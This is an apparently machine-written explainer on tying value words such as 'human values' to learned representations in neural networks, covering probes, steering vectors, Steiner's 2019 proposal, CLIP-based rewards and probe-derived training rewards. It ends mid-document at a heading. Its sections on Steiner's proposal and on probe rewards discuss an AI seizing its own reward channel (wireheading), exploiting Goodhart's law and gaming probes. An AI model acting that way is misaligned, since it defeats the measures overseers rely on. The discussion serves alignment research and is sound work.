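# Tying words such as "human values" to an AI's learned representations

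## What it means to tie a value word to a learned representation

Tying a value word to a learned representation means finding the pattern of activity inside a trained neural network that corresponds to a word such as "kindness" or "human values", then using that pattern to monitor an AI system, change its behaviour or give it a goal. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. A *value term* is an everyday word or phrase that names something people care about. Its *grounding* is the link from the term to a pattern inside the network and, through that pattern, to the states of the world that people use the term to describe.

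People try to tie value words to learned representations because nobody has written a definition of human flourishing that a computer could apply. But a network that has learned to predict billions of sentences must have picked up a good deal about how people use the word "flourishing", and that information is stored somewhere in its numbers. If engineers could find it, they might use it in place of a definition. The risk is that they find only something close to what they wanted, or nothing much at all.

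### From a sentence to a point in space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, feed-forward blocks transform each token's list separately, and both add their results to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state, and its entries are activations. To represent a whole sentence, researchers often use the hidden state at its last token, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Image models work in much the same way on patches of a picture.

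A hidden state is a long list of numbers. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) examined an image model with 768 numbers per layer, and the language models that Sadeghi and Becker used have several thousand. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. A layer's *representation space*, or latent space, is the space of all its possible hidden states.

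A *direction* in this space is a vector along which a concept is more or less present. A sentence's score on a direction $w$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of $w$ and the hidden state $h$ and adding the products. A *region* is a set of points that corresponds to a concept, such as all the hidden states that the network classifies as "dog".

Tětková and colleagues asked whether such regions are convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so for all $x$ and $y$ in the region and every $t$ between 0 and 1, the point $tx + (1-t)y$ is also in the region. They took pairs of hidden states from the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, fed those points through the rest of the network and counted how many kept the class label. The regions were roughly convex in models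 of images, audio, text, human movement and medical scans. The study covered ordinary categories rather than values, but the geometry may still matter for value terms. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, but their union may not be, so "kind and honest" is more likely to correspond to a convex region than "kind or honest". The phrase "human values" covers many different things, so it seems more like a union.

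### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work in this area looks for directions because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that language models encode high-level concepts as linear directions (Nguyen and Leng, 2025, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence partly to a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". That suggests a single gender direction, which one could add to "king" to get close to "queen". The pattern did not hold consistently, however. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one.

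The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, and one older type of network encoded a token's position in nested shells. The weak version is that networks represent *some* features as directions. Many examples support it, including sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, but it is so loose that it is hard to refute and can't be used to predict whether another concept will be represented as a direction.

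Whether a probe finds information in a model can depend on the concept it is trained to detect. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and tried to read the colour of each piece from the model's activations. Linear probes for "black or white" were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "mine or yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The activations contained the information, but in terms the researchers had not tried first. A search for "human values" could fail in the same way if the network represents something similar but divides it up differently.

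### Three recipes for a direction

To find a direction, researchers usually start with two groups of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ denote the hidden states of the $N$ positive and $N$ negative texts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares the main ways to compute a direction from these hidden states.

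The simplest is the **mean difference**, the average of the positive group minus the average of the negative group:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Another is to train a **probe**, a simple classifier that separates the groups with a flat boundary. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, use the standard form, in which the probability that a text shows the concept is

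$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The direction is then $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary.

The last recipe takes the **first principal component**, the direction along which the points spread out most:

$$v = \underset{\lVert u \rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot h)$$

A common variant applies the same formula to the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, therefore uses the labels to choose the sign that makes positive texts score higher on average.

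Suppose a network had only two activations per sentence. Two value-laden sentences lie at (3, 1) and (5, 2), and two neutral ones at (1, 1) and (1, 2). The value-laden pair averages (4, 1.5) and the neutral pair (1, 1.5), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Scaled to length one, this direction is (1, 0). A new sentence with activations (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with it. The neutral sentences average 1 on this scale and the value-laden ones 4, so the new sentence is slightly above the midpoint of 2.5 and counts as value-laden. Its unusually high second coordinate has no effect because the direction is zero in that coordinate.

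A probe that puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the groups gives the same direction, (1,0). The first principal component is about (0.995, 0.099), less than six degrees off, but only because value content happens to vary most among these four sentences. If each sentence's second coordinate is multiplied by ten, as if it tracked sentence length, the principal component moves to within about six degrees of vertical and measures length instead, while the mean difference is still (3,0).

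Im and Li saw this failure in a real model. Their positive and negative examples of corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction from human overseers, differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the principal-component vector. When they used each recipe's vector to push the model toward corrigible answers on multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, the classifier 82% and the principal component of the differences 68%. They also proved that the mean difference is the constant shift that minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. The proof covers only closeness in representation space, and experiments like theirs are the only way to establish how the model behaves after the shift.

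### Reading, steering and having a goal

To *read* a concept is to compute a score and leave the network alone. To *steer* is to change the hidden state while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of the direction:

$$h \to h + a\,v$$

Lee and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it, and the model then kept returning to the bridge in its answers.

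Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that reads a concept best also steers it best, using truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They built a continuous family of directions, from the mean difference at one end to a probe that corrects for the spread within each group at the other, and compared them at equal side effects on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for reading.

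The four toy sentences show how that can happen. The probe at the far end of the family is the Fisher discriminant, which maximises the variance between the groups relative to the variance within them. For these points it is (1,−1). The value-laden sentences score 2 and 3 on it, and the neutral ones score 0 and −1. By that measure, it separates the groups twice as well as (1,0) does. But it works poorly as a push. Adding (3,0) to the neutral sentences moves them to (4,1) and (4,2), among the value-laden ones, whereas adding (3,−3) moves them to (4,−2) and (4,−1), where the network has put no sentences. The two directions also disagree about the new sentence at (3,4), which scores −1 on the Fisher direction, well on the neutral side. The four labelled sentences don't determine which classification is right.

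Adding a single vector to a model's activations sometimes doesn't have the intended effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which studied models that agree too readily with their users, found that a model's activations distinguished mere compliance from agreement on the facts, but adding a vector could not change one without the other. Finer interventions, such as those on individual attention heads, may still change them separately. When a model represents a concept along a curve, steering in a straight line can also move the activations off the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line steering produced predictions far from the intended ones, while steering along the curve produced much closer ones.

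Making a concept an agent's goal takes more than reading the concept from its representations or steering with it. Many agents that learn from reward have a world-model, which predicts what will happen, and a value function, which scores plans by how good their results look. A concept motivates such an agent when plans score highly because the world-model represents their outcomes as falling under the concept. Reading can show that a system recognises kindness, but a con artist also has to recognise kindness, without having it as a goal. Steering a chatbot toward kindness makes its next few sentences kinder without giving it any tendency to look for actions that leave people better treated.

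An agent with a goal also searches for plans that score highly, whereas a probe only scores the sentences it is given. If the agent ranks plans by the first coordinate of the toy example, it will prefer a plan at (50,4) to any plan near the labelled sentences, and nobody has checked what plans that far from the labelled sentences are like.

### Neurons or directions

Researchers dispute whether directions computed from labelled examples are the right thing to look for. The obvious alternative is the single neuron, one hidden unit in a feed-forward block. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, largely gave up on neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image model fired for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network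 with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together.

In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread this evidence, and called the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported work done at Anthropic on what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

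The evidence is weaker for the claim that models need only a few neurons at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Cammarata's 90% figure has not yet been tested independently.

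The dispute matters less for value terms than it might seem. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly it fires, so it supplies a direction that came from training and that no researcher had to fit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what they respond to and what they add. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered the model about as well as trained methods. Part 1 reports that even a single fact usually involves many neurons, so a term as broad as "human values" probably does too.

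### What has to go right

Any attempt to tie a value term to a learned representation raises three questions that need different evidence: whether the term refers to anything stable inside the model, how to locate it, and how much an error in locating it matters.

A value word may not correspond to any stable representation. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test examples, so a direction for "kindness" in one model is weak evidence about another. The direction may not even be evidence about the model it was found in. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and related methods can produce plausible-looking findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging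 study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

A search can also find the wrong concept even when the model represents the right one. Nguyen and Leng note that the pair "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words starting with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards. Jin and colleagues had the same problem when looking for "security", one of ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They had a language model write positive and negative examples. The positive ones were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", while the negative ones hardly touched those subjects, so a classifier trained on them leaned toward digital security. To correct this, they paired each positive text with a negative one that kept the same setting and changed only the value.

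How much such an error matters depends on how the direction is used. The principal component in the toy example was off by less than six degrees, so a point drifts about one unit sideways for every ten units it moves along it. A probe with that error will misjudge a few borderline sentences, and a small push along the direction will have little visible side effect. An agent that pushes a thousand units along the same direction ends up nearly a hundred units off to the side. This is a simple example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measurable stand-in to stop tracking what it stands for when it is optimised hard. The drift would be harmless if the second coordinate measured sentence length, but not if it measured people's freedom to say no.

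## A sentence as the goal: the 2019 proposal and its closest working version

The methods for finding a direction all start from labelled examples. In 2019, the year the language model GPT-2 came out, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, described a way to do without most of them. An engineer would write the goal as an English phrase, such as "human values satisfied". The AI would encode the phrase as a point in its representation space and then choose actions that bring the world, as the AI models it, closer to that point. Steiner presented his account as a post-mortem on an attractive idea. The proposal is now of historical interest, but researchers have since built several of its parts.

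The idea of using words to specify an AI's goal is older still. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists it among the criteria of value that an AI might learn to care about. Under this criterion, the goal is whatever people are talking about when they use certain words. The guide credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Steiner added a sketch of how an AI would get from the words to what they refer to.

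### One space for sentences and the world

A program can hold a decent conversation, and extract facts from what people tell it, without modelling the speakers as people who want things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for the ordinary habit of predicting people from their beliefs and desires instead of from their atoms. In an earlier essay, *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, Steiner argued that AI systems should copy this habit. To help Charlie, who wants to go to the gym, an AI needs a concept of wanting and a concept of a gym, and neither appears in a physical description of Charlie. Everyday sentences are full of such concepts, so Steiner hoped that a model trained to compress a great many sentences would learn the concepts people use to think about one another.

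The design has one internal state with several ways in and out. Write $O_t$ for what the AI senses at time $t$, $S_t$ for its internal state, which is its picture of the world, and $T$ for a piece of text. Training teaches the model four conversions:

$$(O_t, S_t) \to S_{t+1}, \qquad (O_t, S_t) \to O_{t+1}, \qquad T \to S, \qquad S \to T$$

In order, these update the state, predict the next observation, turn a sentence into a state, and describe a state in words. Applying the first and then the last gives $(O_t, S_t) \to T_{t+1}$, a caption for what is about to happen.

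Because every conversion passes through the same compressed state, each can train on its own kind of data, such as video without captions or books without pictures. That reduces the need for text matched by hand to situations. Steiner wanted words to attach to the state rather than the raw camera feed, since an AI with preferences about its camera feed could satisfy them with a good enough picture. Video and text share associations but not dynamics. When a glass falls, it breaks next in the world, but the next sentence in a novel may be about the guest who dropped it.

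Steiner also wanted training to push the model to form a concept for each word, which he called "greedy reification". If the model learns to link the word "dog" to dogs in its world-model, perhaps it will also learn to link "human values" to human values.

### An axis of goodness

With the model trained, the engineer encodes a phrase and tells the AI to make the world like that. Steiner did not fix a scoring rule. The simplest is a dot product:

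$$g = \mathrm{encode}(\text{"human values satisfied"}), \qquad a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, g \cdot S_{\text{later}} \mid a \,\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action after which the AI expects the later state of the world to score highest along $g$.

Steiner thought "You did what we wanted" was a bad choice of phrase because an AI can make it true by changing what people want. "Human values as of 2020" removes that incentive but fixes the goal to a date. Steiner saw little harm in also naming enjoyment, friendship, love, learning and interesting lives.

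The AI then treats the phrase's vector as the axis of goodness. Steiner wrote that "the entire dream" is that the space holds enough common sense that "small perturbations of the vector won't screw up the future". Steiner added that this claim should have testable statistical consequences, but did not work them out.

The proposal sometimes treats the phrase as marking a *point* and sometimes as marking an *axis*. If it marks a point, the AI is finished once the world gets there, and a small error still leaves the world near where it should be. An AI that follows an axis can always go further, and a small error grows as it does, as in the earlier toy example.

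*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) hypothesizes that people's values exist mainly as webs of linguistic associations in a roughly linear vector space, and depend only loosely on innate drives. If so, the embedding of a short phrase is the right kind of object to look for. *Natural language alignment*, a later essay in the same spirit as Steiner's, addresses the objection that a command of a few words holds too little information to specify what people care about. It replies that the command doesn't have to hold the information because the model's training data already does, just as a ten-digit telephone number can reach one person among billions because the telephone network already exists. This reply is sound only if the model has learned a representation of what people care about that the command can pick out.

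### Alien concepts

An AI can match all its training examples and still have learned the wrong concept. Steiner called this the problem of alien concepts. He imagined an image classifier that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur, which works until it is shown a hairless dog, or fur with no dog in it. An AI trained to recognise "human values" could similarly learn surface features that happened to accompany good outcomes in the training data.

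Later experience with large models has eased the worry for ordinary cases. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's systems are first trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to grasp early on what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". *Natural Categories Update* draws a similar lesson from textual inversion, a technique that uses a few pictures of an object to find a location in an image model's latent space that represents it. The essay contrasts this with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to train a system to point at particular things in its environment. But the location only determines what an image model draws, and does not give any system the goal of creating the object.

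*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* tested whether human-like representations help an agent learn what people value. The agents played a multi-armed bandit, a game of repeated choices in which the player must discover the payoffs. The choices were short descriptions of actions, and the payoffs were people's judgements of those actions on ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. Human-like representations helped the agents learn these judgements and explore safely as they learned.

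New situations are harder. In *Robert Miles's Shortform*, Miles argues that people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and that how they revise them depends on their values. A perfect copy of today's human concepts would therefore not determine how to extend them. Steiner, in a reply, recognised this as the old problem of alien concepts. A comment on *Natural language alignment* gives the example of an AI tasked with helping humans flourish, which may at some point decide that certain AIs count as "human" for moral purposes. No collection of present-day sentences determines whether that would be a mistake.

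Conversely, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, models trained on trillions of tokens derive concepts that may have no counterpart in human vocabulary. The researchers give those concepts new words and have the models explain them.

### An AI that writes its own report

In the discussion of Steiner's proposal, one reader objected that the AI could cheat. Some of its training consists of text matched to situations, and the most accurate theory of where that text comes from is a physical one, in which somebody presses keys and characters arrive over a wire. An AI that has learned this theory, and has the goal of making the world match "human values satisfied", could simply seize the wire and send itself that sentence. This is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes over the signal meant to measure its success.

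Steiner called the problem serious but thought that the rest of the training would tend to counteract it. Most of that training compresses text and experience into one space without any matched pairs, which favours patterns that language and the world share. In such a space, a world where machines guard a hijacked text channel should lie near sentences about machines guarding a text channel, and far from "human values satisfied". Steiner kept some matched pairs in the design because they establish roughly the intended link between words and things much faster.

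Steiner pointed out a gap in this reply. With unlimited computing power, the unmatched training would discover the keyboard too. Steiner was unsure whether that would matter, since the model would still know how descriptions ordinarily correspond to the world. The defence therefore depends on which of two accurate theories the phrase becomes attached to, and no step in the scheme ensures that it is the intended one.

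### Goodhart's law and Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, summarising the scheme in an alignment research newsletter, wrote that it had no protection against Goodhart's law. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring state will tend to find states that the encoder scores too highly. Steiner had reached much the same conclusion, and suggested looking for a way to choose actions that puts less stress on the concepts, or a way to train the AI that makes its later choices more like those it was trained on.

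Shah also noted that the scheme does not obviously address metaethics, the question of what makes some values the right ones to follow. Steiner similarly said that the AI might translate "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions without modelling people as they would want to be modelled. For example, an AI could model a smoker who wishes to quit as valuing either cigarettes or quitting, and the sentence "human values satisfied" would fit both models.

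Shah was less worried than this summary suggests, because he expected ordinary progress in machine learning to supply the common sense. He thought that part of understanding an instruction is knowing not to follow it literally to extremes. An AI that understood "make people happy" would know that this didn't mean putting drugs in the water supply. Shah thought the hard part was getting the AI to act on that understanding.

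Whether this answers the Goodhart objection depends on which part of the system understands the phrase. In Steiner's scheme, the phrase becomes a vector, and a planner searches for states that score well on it. Common sense about extremes helps only if the encoder gives extreme states low scores, including states that no training text describes. When a language model picks the actions itself, its common sense can inform every step. A comment on *Natural language alignment* notes that agents pursuing goals in plain English already exist, which gives Shah some support. Another comment warns that a simple pairing of a language model with a separate planner leads parts of the system to exploit the language model's errors.

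Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, proposes a different sentence as the goal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Herd would have the AGI follow instructions, or do what people mean and check with them first, which avoids having to specify human values precisely. Checking gives people a chance to catch a misreading, so the AGI's first interpretation does not have to be right. Checking works only while people can understand what the AGI is asking them to approve.

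### A robot that learned to kneel from a caption

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest working version of the idea. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to adopt poses, each described only by a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The reward came from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, which map into the same latent space. Training on captioned pictures had pulled each picture toward its own caption and away from others. For a prompt $l$ and a rendered image $\psi(s)$ of the scene in state $s$, the reward is the cosine similarity of their encodings:

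$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The software encodes the prompt once and the scene at every step, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the total similarity.

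This is Steiner's shared space without the world-model. CLIP does not predict what happens next, and it scores a picture rather than a modelled state of the world. A photograph of a kneeling robot placed in front of the camera could therefore earn the reward just as kneeling would, although the simulated robot had no photograph to use.

The robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time, and one member of the team judged 100 attempts per pose. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the simulated body's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. They attribute the other two failures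 to CLIP, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing.

The robot's success at kneeling depended heavily on how the scene looked. It succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera was also better placed. The goal and the robot's body stayed the same. CLIP had learned from photographs, and it scored poses less accurately when the images looked less like photographs.

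So did model size. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four versions of CLIP on kneeling, and the three smaller ones produced a success rate of 0% while the largest produced 100%. They also compared each version's rewards with a person's yes-or-no labels, using a distance that for goals of this kind reduces to

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and label, so that 0 means perfect agreement. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew. The success rate jumped all at once, and the smooth curve gave no way to predict where. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, reported the same trend at Google DeepMind two months later: larger models of this type gave more accurate rewards, and more capable agents followed.

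### Removing what the goal does not mention

An image encoding also records lighting, background and much else that has nothing to do with the pose. To filter this out, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second prompt that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the encodings of the baseline, the goal and the current image, each scaled to length one, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The *goal-baseline regularised* reward is

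$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine similarity, because $\lVert \mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length one. With $\alpha = 1$ only the image's position along the line counts. The direction of that line, $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{b}$, is the mean difference from the previous section, computed with one sentence in each group.

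Suppose the space had three dimensions, with the baseline at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the goal at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a third coordinate that measures odd lighting. An ordinary picture of a standing robot lies at the baseline, and a picture of a kneeling robot in odd light lies at (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Plain cosine similarity to the goal is 0.96 for the standing picture and 0.60 for the kneeling one, so the wrong pose gets the higher reward. Projection onto the line through the baseline and the goal puts the kneeling picture four-fifths of the way to the goal and raises its score to 0.998, while the standing picture still scores 0.96.

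The projection helps here because it discards only lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the line captured everything relevant, so they left $\alpha$ adjustable, and most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1. On the simple task of driving a car up a hill, combining regularisation with realistic textures gave a reward that rose steadily toward the top.

The same geometry partly answers Steiner's question about small perturbations. If we replace $\mathbf{g}$ with a slightly different unit vector $\mathbf{g}'$, no image's score changes by more than $\varepsilon = \lVert \mathbf{g}'-\mathbf{g}\rVert$. The image that scores best under $\mathbf{g}'$ therefore scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best image when both are scored with $\mathbf{g}$. Because every vector is scaled to length one, an agent cannot drift without limit by pushing ever further along a direction.

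But a slightly lower score can mean losing much of what people wanted. In the example, a standing robot scores only 0.04 below a perfect match to the goal. If the goal vector tilts a little more than eight degrees toward the baseline, the standing robot outranks the perfect match, but an equal tilt toward the lighting coordinate leaves their order unchanged. Whether a perturbation is harmless depends on its direction, and an engineer who knew the direction could correct it.

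### Probe readings as a training reward

Since 2023, researchers have moved from pictures to the activations of language models, and from encoded prompts to directions and probes fitted to labels. Companies already use one such direction to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well with it. The reward model is a language model in which a single weight vector $w_r$ replaces the usual output layer, so an answer with final hidden state $h$ scores $w_r \cdot h$, up to a constant. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats this vector as the natural axis for analysing them. Its makers tried the library on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers each.

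That is literally an axis of goodness, although it comes from many human judgements of answers rather than from encoding the words "human values". It measures what those judges preferred to read.

Other researchers look for rewards inside ordinary language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several attempts, including one that answers yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without using labels, and others that use a model's internal signals to guide its training or choose the best of several drafts.

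Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and trained a language model on probe readings. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. They had it write long answers to factual questions, and a stronger model with web search labelled each claim as supported or not. They used these labels to train one probe to locate claims in the text and another to estimate the chance that a claim is false.

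When the second probe fires, the system asks Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The original Gemma gives ratings in words for legibility and for staying on topic, and the reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by these ratings.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. If the probes read the new model's own activations, it might learn to rearrange them and keep making things up. With the frozen copy, the new model can affect the probes' readings only through the text it writes.

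The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model's unaided answers accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing added 35 points by making the rest of the answer more accurate, and the corrected claims themselves added 13. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when it had the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training on the reward.

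The probes captured something that the model could not put into words. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim, and choosing among them by probe beat choosing by Gemma's own ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. Probe rewards for the first 300 training steps also cost only about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

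Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had gamed the reward. It made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it had not simply become vague. They concluded that, in this case, learning to be accurate was easier than evading the probe, but said that more optimisation might change that. The same stronger model supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any mistake it makes consistently would go unnoticed in both steps, although the team also checked samples by hand.

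### From "kneeling" to "human values"

An image can show whether a robot is kneeling, but not whether the people in a cheerful street chose to be there or what they gave up for it. A single frame also leaves out the past and the future. Steiner's modelled state of the world was meant to include this information, but CLIP's encoding of an image does not. Language-model activations may encode more of it, as they evidently encode whether a claim is true.

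Kneeling is also a goal the robot can finish. Once it is on its knees, it has little reason to do anything but stay there, and extra intelligence would not make it kneel much better. "Human values satisfied" has no such endpoint, so a capable agent could keep improving its score by changing the world in ways that no caption in the training data describes. The phrase gives the least guidance about those changes.

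The failed poses suggest a problem for this larger goal. CLIP could distinguish kneeling from standing but not crossed arms from arms at the sides, and the differences between a flourishing society and a contented one may be just as slight. Larger models should make finer distinctions, as Rocamonde and colleagues expected. They also expected the risk of a wrong reward to grow for tasks that are hard to state in one prompt. They recommended independent monitoring and a dialogue with the user about what the task is.

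Someone also has to check the result. A person can count the seconds a robot spends on its knees in a video, or check many factual claims with a web search. To judge whether human values are satisfied, a person would first have to decide whose values count and what to do when they conflict. Using the phrase "human values" was supposed to spare the engineers that decision.

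## A single axis for morality or wellbeing in language-model embeddings

Steiner hoped that an encoded phrase would point along an axis of goodness. Other researchers have looked for such an axis without encoding a phrase. A model trained on human writing might already arrange actions from wrong to right, or situations from miserable to pleasant, along a line in its representation space, and a few dozen examples might be enough to find it. The best-known attempts, from 2021 to 2024, used models that are long out of date, but researchers still use the methods and data from those attempts.

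### The moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, searched for the axis in BERT, a model Google released in 2018. They started with 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" and "slaughter" through neutral ones such as "dream" to "compliment" and "smile". They put each verb into ten question templates, including "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". They then used a version of BERT trained to represent whole sentences to turn each question into an embedding, a single list of numbers, and averaged the ten embeddings for each verb.

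The *moral direction* $\mathbf{m}$ is the first principal component of these 54 averages. A new phrase with embedding $\mathbf{u}$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\lvert \mathbf{u}_{\text{kill people}}\cdot\mathbf{m}\rvert}$$

so "kill people", the most extreme phrase, scores −1.

This recipe uses no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied much of the information that labels would have. The team took the verbs from lists of positive and negative actions that an earlier method had produced, and added neutral ones. With these verbs, the first component explained about 26% of the variance. With randomly chosen verbs, it explained about 15%, and its scores correlated only moderately, or not at all, with people's judgements.

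For those judgements, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries answered yes or no to 117 questions about what one should do. The share of yes answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, had a correlation of 0.78 with the moral direction in one group and 0.79 in the other. Some individual scores show what a correlation of that size leaves room for:

| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
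|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The direction separates killing time from killing people, so it depends on more than the verb. But it gives eating meat almost the same score as cannibalism.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS, a large collection of everyday moral examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The statements in each pair differ by a few words that change the moral verdict. For example, one might describe shooting at a paper target and the other shooting at a person. The direction correctly identified the better statement in 84% of the pairs.

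They then used the axis to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. Before GPT-2 added a word, their software scored the text so far with each likely next word added, and removed the words that brought the score below a threshold. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of the prompts without the filter and for 29% with its strictest setting. A crude axis works well enough for this kind of filter because the filter only removes words that GPT-2 was already likely to produce. If the axis misjudges eating meat, for example, the filter wrongly blocks a few sentences about food.

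### The same axis in five languages

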